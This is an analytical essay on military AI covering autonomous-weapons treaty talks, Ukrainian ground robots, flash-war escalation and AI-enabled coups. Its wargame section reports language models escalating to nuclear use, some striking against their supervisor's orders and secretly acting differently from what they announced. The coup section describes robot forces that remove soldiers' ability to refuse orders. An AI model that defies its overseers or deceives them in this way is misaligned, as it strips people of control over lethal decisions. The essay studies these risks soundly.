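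Requiring a person to approve each target may not limit the killing much. Vesti.bg reports on an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Guardian into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to identify thousands of suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Early in the war, officers may have spent as little as 20 seconds assessing each target. Israel disputes the account and describes Lavender as a tool that supports its analysts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, and 56 people could approve 10,000. An attacker whose drones flew themselves could have people approve every target this quickly and lose little of the advantage that Russell describes.

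Russell told the Lords that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly the weapons he had warned about were arriving, because they are technically much easier to build than a self-driving car. He attributed part of the delay to legal caution. A commander who bombs a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith, but one who launches a machine known to confuse civilians with soldiers has deliberately used an indiscriminate weapon. If he is right, this caution will weaken as recognition software improves, and it never restrained people who want to kill civilians.

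The scenario would become more likely if anti-personnel drones that choose their own targets were sold openly, if their price fell towards that of a landmine, or if an armed group captured a large stock of them. It would become less likely if cheap defences could protect crowds as well as military bases.

### The attempt to write a treaty

Russell told the Lords that he would ban the physical weapons rather than the software, with inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He would require every piloted drone to have a physical gap between its onboard computer and the circuits that fire the weapon, so that nobody could make it autonomous with a software update. The war in Ukraine has made it harder to win support for such a rule, because armies now want drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators.

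Most governments say they want binding rules of some kind. The UN General Assembly has taken up the subject every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In October 2026 the committee vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. In the full Assembly, 152 states voted in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reported. The Assembly's vote in December 2025 was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

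Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed level as their demands have grown. In 2025 the majority asked the experts in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026 the majority called for the negotiations themselves. The five opponents that year were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

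These resolutions are not binding. The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons. The text was a step towards treaty talks. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

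The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. The United States proposed to spread any negotiations over five years.

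The opposition was wider than these three states. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Britain has said it will not develop fully autonomous weapons, but Russell told the Lords that its definition was so narrow that it covered only weapons that may never exist. China abstained in the October vote and then, in Geneva, expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one.

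Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction but said that the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

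The conference left the instrument's legal status open. During their two-year mandate, the government experts will also recommend one, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the missed opportunity, wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on weapons that target people would cover the film's drones but not machines that shoot down missiles.

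Opponents of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that machines free from fear, anger and fatigue could strike more precisely than soldiers under stress. That could be true of a particular strike, but it doesn't answer the scaling argument that a more precise weapon can still lead to more deaths if it makes attacks cheap enough to multiply. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) compares the precision argument to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. Existing law has a more basic weakness, since the massacres in the film are already illegal and happen anyway. Russell's case for a new treaty is that inspectors could find a factory before anyone used its weapons.

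States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A majority could adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind governments that refused to join. That is a serious drawback for Russell's plan, which depends on stopping mass production in the countries most capable of it.

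## Ukraine's ground robots and the humanoid soldier

Small attack drones have also created a need for ground robots in Ukraine. So many Russian drones now search for targets near the front line that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring in supplies or take out the wounded, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ukraine therefore sends unmanned ground vehicles, which are wheeled, tracked or legged military robots. They are probably the closest thing to a robot army that exists, though they mostly carry loads by remote control.

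### Supply runs

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August and a record 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day. News reports disagree about what the January figure includes. Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”* (2026) describes it as combat and logistics missions, while Military Times describes the August total as logistics and evacuation missions. If both descriptions were right, the two figures would not be comparable.

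*Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), published by Censor.NET, gives the ministry's monthly figures for logistics and evacuation missions from January onwards. The first six months add up to 66,294, which matches the rounded total in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Haber.ba's label therefore seems to be a mistake, and the number of missions did more than triple between January and August. Growth then slowed, from about 19 per cent a month to about 12 per cent.

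Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so part of the growth in recorded missions may come from better record-keeping. Much of it is probably real, since by August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. The count leaves out failed missions, so it can't show how often the robots get through.

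The vast majority of missions are supply runs carrying 200 to 300 kilograms. Ground robots also lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones, attack positions and bring back wounded soldiers. Rescue by robot is still rare. Soldiers of Ukraine's Lava drone regiment told RBC-Ukraine that ground robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations.

Military Times reports that a human operator controls almost every robot, usually through the satellite internet service Starlink. An armed robot of this kind is a remote-controlled gun, not an autonomous weapon. The Lava regiment claimed in November that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. Such a robot could keep going after losing its signal. But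 the Lava robot was only driving, and soldiers can't easily scan a route through enemy-held territory.

### Assaults without infantry

Ukrainian units have reported several attacks in which machines replaced infantry. In December 2024 a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade said on television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of unmanned machines, some of them carrying machine guns. He did not say when the attack took place, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that unmanned machines alone had captured a position and taken prisoners for the first time in the war.

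Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* describes footage that Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment released of ground robots firing heavy machine guns. The commander of the regiment's drone battalion said that all the robots returned and that Russian soldiers had reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising that robots were shooting at them.

The largest reported attack is also one of the least certain. Russian military channels published footage of what they described as 28 Ukrainian robots attacking near Lyman in late October 2026. They said 20 of the robots carried grenade launchers, eight carried explosives, and Russian drones repelled the attack. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) found no Ukrainian confirmation as of 6 November and treats the number of robots, the outcome and whether infantry took part as open questions. The Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal nevertheless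 called it the first assault in history to use only robots, in an article that also mentions a successful attack by three robots in May.

Ground robots also took part in Vivaldi, a longer Ukrainian operation near Lyman. Its commander said it had recovered 277 square kilometres by mid-October, but that figure is for infantry, drones and robots combined. Russia has also used armed ground robots. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reports that they supported an assault near Avdiivka in March 2024, but it reports no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of them at once.

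Robots can take a trench on their own, but they can't hold it for long. The Indian Express points out that even after an assault by robots alone, people have to enter the captured position and secure it. A ground robot carries little energy and ammunition, and it needs someone to recharge, reload and repair it. One small Ukrainian model from 2024 could drive for 40 to 50 minutes at average speed, or up to two hours at low speed. A parked robot uses less power, but it still can't clear a jammed gun or fetch more ammunition.

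### The Army of Robots

Mykhailo Fedorov wants robots to eventually replace Ukraine's infantry. He launched the country's "Army of Drones" in 2022 as minister for digital transformation, and was later defence minister until Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. On 26 September he announced an "Army of Robots" at a technology conference in Lviv. He says it will invest in defence companies, start its own projects and test robots with troops.

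Accounts of the project's goals differ. According to The Indian Express, Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault without infantry to succeed within twelve. Military Times describes the first goal more loosely, as a confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) describes the twelve-month goal as an operation in which robots and drones work together and communicate through algorithms.

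If Zelensky's claim of April 2026 is true, Ukraine had already carried out a successful assault without infantry before Fedorov made it a goal. A mixed force that coordinated itself would be a much bigger step. The deadlines for the two goals fall in late March and late September 2027. At the end of September 2026, Fedorov told Forbes Ukraine that he expected a first prototype within about a month. By the end of November there seemed to be no public report of a prototype or of success with either goal.

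It is unclear who is paying for the Army of Robots. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir, was the first investor in a defence company that Fedorov had announced a few weeks earlier, but that doesn't make him a backer of the Army of Robots. Fedorov has not identified the organisation behind it, and told Military Times only that there were "some funds" for the first companies, which he declined to name.

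The first robots would do modest jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a sensor's battery or launching a drone. Soldiers have to stay close to today's ground robots to do similar chores. A machine that did them reliably might change the war more than one that could fire a rifle, because it would weaken one of the main reasons for people to be there. It would also test Lee's expectation that people will still be needed to carry parts and repair robots.

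Fedorov says that such machines now cost $40,000 to $70,000 and that the price must fall to between $10,000 and $20,000. He thinks Ukraine may need tens of thousands of them. Twenty thousand would cost $800 million to $1.4 billion at today's prices, and $200 million to $400 million at his target price.

The project's publicity is inconsistent about human control. Its website calls for full autonomy, according to Tio.ch's *Le guerre del futuro (prossimo) le combatteranno i robot*, but the launch video's narrator says people control the machines from a safe distance.

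### Foundation's Phantom

The American company Foundation Future Industries wants to sell its humanoid robot, the Phantom MK-1, to armies, and it sent two to Ukraine in February 2026. The company's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former US marine, wants a robot that can use any weapon a person can, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, which relays reporting by TIME.

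RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes Foundation's trial in Ukraine as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that Foundation calls it the first operational use of humanoids in a war zone but has not disclosed the location. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to discuss the project with CNBC, and the Pentagon did not comment, so most of what the public knows about the trial comes from the company.

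Some of the company's disclosures are unflattering and so easier to believe. The MK-1 had a short battery life and poor protection against damp and dust, and it could not carry heavy loads. The trial also showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints and must be able to get up after a fall. But Foundation has an interest in publicising faults that its next model is supposed to fix. It presented that model, the Phantom MK2, in November, and says it can carry 91 kilograms and work in bad weather. Production is due to start early in 2027. Foundation says its military work currently concentrates on logistics, but it does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. It promises that a person would make the final decision on the use of force.

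Foundation's $24 million in Pentagon contracts is weak evidence that the US military wants humanoid soldiers. The contracts fund research on inspection, logistics and the handling of weapons, and don't commit anyone to buying a robot force. Attack of the Fanboy's *What is the humanoid robot startup backed by Eric Trump?* reports that a person with knowledge of the deal told CNBC the contracts came from Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in late 2024. Foundation based the MK-1 on an earlier Boardwalk robot. If this account is right, the Pentagon didn't originally choose Foundation or the Phantom for this work.

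The company is also short of money. It missed payroll on 30 October, and in November its employees learned that they had lost their health benefits, according to Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup*. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told staff this was "a timing issue, not an existential one". He is relying on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate that was preparing to invest $150 million, according to internal emails described in The Korea Times' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026). Base Group has confirmed only that it is considering an investment.

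In July Foundation was aiming to make at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. The unpaid wages are one good reason to doubt this. Another is that the company raised money in 2024 with a claim that General Motors had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied the claim, and LeBlanc said he was embarrassed by the marketing material, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*.

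### Why wheels and tracks are ahead

All ground robots have trouble with power and communication. Jacob Parakilas of the research organisation RAND Europe points to their limited range, since they can't be recharged on the battlefield. Hills and vegetation interfere with radio links near the ground, and the enemy jams them. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming but can get damaged, so designers now tend to provide both radio and cable, according to Newstream's *Humanoidní robot pro boj*. The operator sees through a camera close to the ground and relies on a drone overhead for a wider view, which makes it hard to coordinate dozens of robots at once.

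A humanoid has all these problems and also has to keep its balance. Wheels and tracks are simpler and cheaper than legs, and they survive damage better. A humanoid relies on about 20 motors to move, and all of them have to work properly, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*.

The difference in load greatly affects the cost of a supply run. Suppose a unit needs 250 kilograms of ammunition, and the enemy destroys a robot on one trip in ten, whatever its shape. The loss rate is invented for illustration. CNBC reported the MK-1's load, and the MK2's load is the company's own figure.

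| Robot | Load per trip | Trips for 250 kg | Expected robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled or tracked robot | 250 kg | 1 | 0.1 |
| Phantom MK-1 | 20 kg | 13 | 1.3 |
| Phantom MK2 | 91 kg | 3 | 0.3 |

A humanoid would have to be much cheaper or much harder to hit to make up for this. The Phantom is not obviously cheap, since commercial customers pay about $100,000 a year to lease one.

Foundation's better argument is that bunkers, buildings and weapons already fit the human body. A humanoid could enter a bunker that a drone can't reach, and it could use a rifle that the army already owns. That may be enough to justify a few humanoids for jobs like searching a building. For most other jobs it is easier to build a machine for the task, such as a tracked vehicle with a gun fixed to it, which doesn't need hands. By June 2026, Ukraine had approved 50 new models of ground robot that year, compared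 with 60 in all of 2025. Foundation doesn't expect humanoids to replace drones.

### Fewer dead soldiers or more wars

LeBlanc says there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Ukraine's supply runs support this view, because they send machines along routes where drones would otherwise target people. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the defence ministry says only that each mission "potentially" saves lives. Robots saved about 31 lives in October if one run in a thousand would have killed a soldier, and about 314 if one in a hundred would have. Both estimates are too high if some of those runs would not have happened without robots. The people who recharge and reload the robots in the field are also in danger.

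Critics answer that governments may fight more often if robots reduce their soldiers' deaths, because the prospect of many deaths is a reason to avoid war. According to bzh.life, experts in TIME's report warned that humanoid soldiers could lower the political and ethical barriers to starting a conflict. This argument about motives is plausible, but as reported it does not rest on any comparison of wars fought with and without robots.

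The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the argument, because Russia invaded before either army had large numbers of ground robots. But it shows that heavy losses don't always restrain a government. In December 2024 Ukraine's military put Russian losses at about 768,000, a figure generally taken to include the wounded, missing and captured as well as the dead, and Russia kept attacking. Robots would probably make more difference to a government that fears its voters' reaction to casualties.

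Foundation claims that robot armies would make escalation less likely. The company argues that if humanoids were widespread, no side would have a tactical advantage, and the effect would resemble nuclear deterrence. The comparison is weak because nuclear weapons deter by threatening to destroy cities, whereas a war that destroyed only robots would mainly cost money. A more convincing argument is that robots could help a country with few soldiers defend itself, and so discourage a larger neighbour from invading.

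Robots could save soldiers' lives but make wars more common. If they halved the number of deaths in an average war, total deaths would fall unless wars became at least twice as frequent. But a side's robots directly protect only its own soldiers. A rich country with a robot army might lose almost nobody in a war against a poor one and kill as many enemy soldiers and civilians as before. In that case, even a small rise in the number of wars could increase total deaths.

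## Accidental war between automated militaries

A war could also begin by accident even if both governments' automated forces work much as designed. Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, calls this a flash war, in which the two forces react to each other faster than people can intervene, and an incident becomes a war that neither side chose. The name comes from the flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices when trading programs react to one another. Scharre made the comparison in a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article excerpted by CNAS (2018).

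Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. Both governments let the software return fire, because a fleet that waits for permission might be destroyed first. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires two shots. The other side's software returns fire, and the first side's software then fires again.

Whether the incident grows depends on the size of each reply. If the first attack is two shots and every reply has one and a half times as many shots as the attack before it, the tenth reply has about 115. If every reply is a fifth smaller than the attack before it, the firing soon dies out. These invented figures illustrate that speed alone doesn't cause escalation, but it does reduce the time people have to stop it. Commanders have five minutes before the tenth reply if each reply takes 30 seconds, and five hours if each takes half an hour.

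Governments might accept this risk because they fear a faster opponent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

The weakest part of the scenario is the step from five minutes of firing to a war. People would have to decide to keep fighting after the machines had run out of ammunition. They might do so because they can't tell an accident from a surprise attack, or because they expect a second attack and want to strike first. Liao himself says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

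### The crash of 6 May 2010

The joint report by the two US market regulators traces the crash to a large sale. At 2.32 pm, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target rate of sale was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

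At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the contract's price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because so many firms had withdrawn that hardly any serious offers were left. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier level by three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The blog post *Flash War* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

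Another explanation of the crash, besides the regulators', involves Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. US prosecutors later charged him, and he admitted placing large orders that he meant to cancel. If his orders contributed, the crash is also an example of a deliberate feint setting off other people's software.

The five-second halt worked because every trader in the contract had to use the same exchange. Its operator could stop them all at once, so no trader had to pause while a rival carried on. In a war, nobody can stop both sides this way. If only one navy stops firing, the other can attack without being fired on, and a sinking, unlike a trade, can't be cancelled afterwards.

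After the crash, the stock markets added automatic halts for individual shares. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes these halts as a model for military AI. A government could set a similar limit on its own forces, such as a rule that an automatic reply may never be larger than the attack. In the strait, the attacks would grow more slowly if one side had this rule and stop growing if both did. However, each side would have to trust its own limit during a fight without being able to inspect the other's.

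In another respect, the analogy overstates how fast a war could unfold. A price can fall in a millisecond, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and militaries run out of weapons. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace or between forces that are already within range of each other.

### A false alarm and two friendly aircraft

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

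Petrov used his knowledge of what an American attack would probably look like, which the warning system did not have. In her summary of an interview with Scharre for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez asks whether an AI system would have made the same judgement. Software could contain a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. Still, the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. Petrov later admitted that he had not been certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported an attack.

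Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews with less time to decide trusted mistaken warnings from Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles and shoot them down. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly was apparently not working, and the crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. On 2 April, another Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, and its unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

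A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That training was reasonable for a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that hesitates may die. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), 40,000 flights would produce four false missiles, which could be a large share of all the missiles the crews saw.

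The Tornado's crew died even though there was a human in the loop. A person who has a minute to decide, little independent information and good reason to fear delay will probably confirm what the screen shows. Petrov had a second source to check and a strong reason to doubt the first. The conditions under which a person decides may matter more for preventing a flash war than whether a rule requires someone to press the button.

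### Wargames with people and with language models

RAND, an American research organisation, tested the speed argument in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented governments in an East Asian crisis and decided how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the degree of autonomy to signal resolve, which suggests that a government might remove human control just as a crisis was getting worse. A single game can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

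Later experiments replaced the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight fictional countries interact for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

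All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant reduction in escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of those by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

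*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave each model more room to reason and deceive. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

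| Share of its games in which a model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

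Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began by accident. Payne's program gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible learned that this was a mistake. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes. Of all the experiments, these two games come closest to a war that nobody chose, but the accidents were so destructive only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated almost to the highest level.

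The rules of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore carried a definite penalty, while destroying cities caused no public anger or grief. This may explain much of the refusal to back down.

Models choose nuclear use much less often when they make a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios on escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of answers. Random choice among the five options would have produced a threat or use in 40 per cent.

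Repetition explains part of the contrast with Payne's 95 per cent. His games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rules and the pressure of the game probably explain much of the rest. A small risk per decision can therefore add up to a large one if a system makes many decisions in a long crisis.

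*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring behaviour from six models, which were compared with human players in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to the people's in the first rounds and then diverged, and the models justified their actions mainly in terms of stability and cooperation. But cautious language can accompany extreme action, as when GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign in Payne's study as "controlled".

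### From a simulated choice to a real command system

The language-model experiments test which actions a model picks from a list. None of them tests Scharre's claim about speed, because the program waits until every model has answered. A real command system also has sensors, communication links, procedures for confirming orders and officers who may refuse them, and any of these could stop a bad decision or make it worse. The software that would fire first in a flash war is also more likely to resemble the Patriot's software than a chatbot.

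The models' answers are also unstable, which is a reason for caution about using them in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tested nine models, reports that some recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A simulation may therefore measure how models play games rather than how they would advise a government.

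Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He expects them to help select targets, judge how far a crisis has escalated and communicate with the other side. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. The Patriot crews' trust in their software makes this worry credible.

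### How automation could prevent a war

Automation can also give leaders more time. A government whose defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically can survive an attack and find out what happened before deciding whether to retaliate. With a second, independent set of sensors, Petrov could have learned much sooner that no missiles were coming.

People also make fatal errors. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A system that alerted the crew to the discrepancy might have saved the passengers.

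Machines can also make an incident less provocative. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found it harder to call off the strike.

A military can get most of these benefits by automating its sensors and defences without automating retaliation, which is what creates the danger of a flash war. However, the other side's software may not be able to tell an interceptor from an attack missile. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models can process more information than people, and faster, but that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down.

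### Human control and the incident channel

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. These commitments make an automatic nuclear launch less likely, but other governments can't easily verify them, and a leader who keeps the promise can still rely on a false warning. They also don't cover conventional weapons, with which a flash war would probably begin. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rule for conventional weapons either.

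Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Taken literally, the requirement that humans always be involved would rule out every weapon that returns fire by itself, but the limit on "major military actions" might permit most of them. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

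The two governments are also setting up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, along with a dialogue on AI that was due to meet again by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By the end of November there seemed to be no public report that the dialogue had met again.

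It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a clash between drones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects a typical alert to concern an AI agent that has broken into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

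The two governments could speak by telephone after the first five minutes of firing in the strait, too late to prevent it but before they decide whether to continue. A decision to continue would turn the exchange of fire into a war. The side whose drone mistook the flare would have to convince the other that it was telling the truth about the mistake. This would be easier if the two militaries had already agreed what evidence to share, such as the drone's recordings.

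## A robot force that obeys one person

Someone could also turn a country's automated forces against it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a government. Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which studies AI strategy. The paper assumes AI far more capable than today's, better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and able to run robots that fully replace soldiers. It makes no claim about how many people would want to seize power this way.

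### Why a coup needs other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Davidson and colleagues, but armies in established democracies have rarely even attempted one. A general who plans a coup has to find soldiers who will take part and keep the others from intervening. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse.

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They had some of the army's best paratroopers. On the second evening de Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many refused their officers' orders. The revolt collapsed within days, partly because of the conscripts' refusal and partly because many senior officers had declined to commit themselves.

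The broadcast mattered because soldiers care about what other soldiers will do. In the August 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations to convince everyone that they have already won. If soldiers believe this, a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that opposes the coup, because nobody in the majority knows how many others feel the same.

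Soldiers' refusal to obey doesn't always prevent an attack. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army fired on the crowds. Robots would remove the possibility of refusal, a check that has sometimes failed but that plotters have had to take into account.

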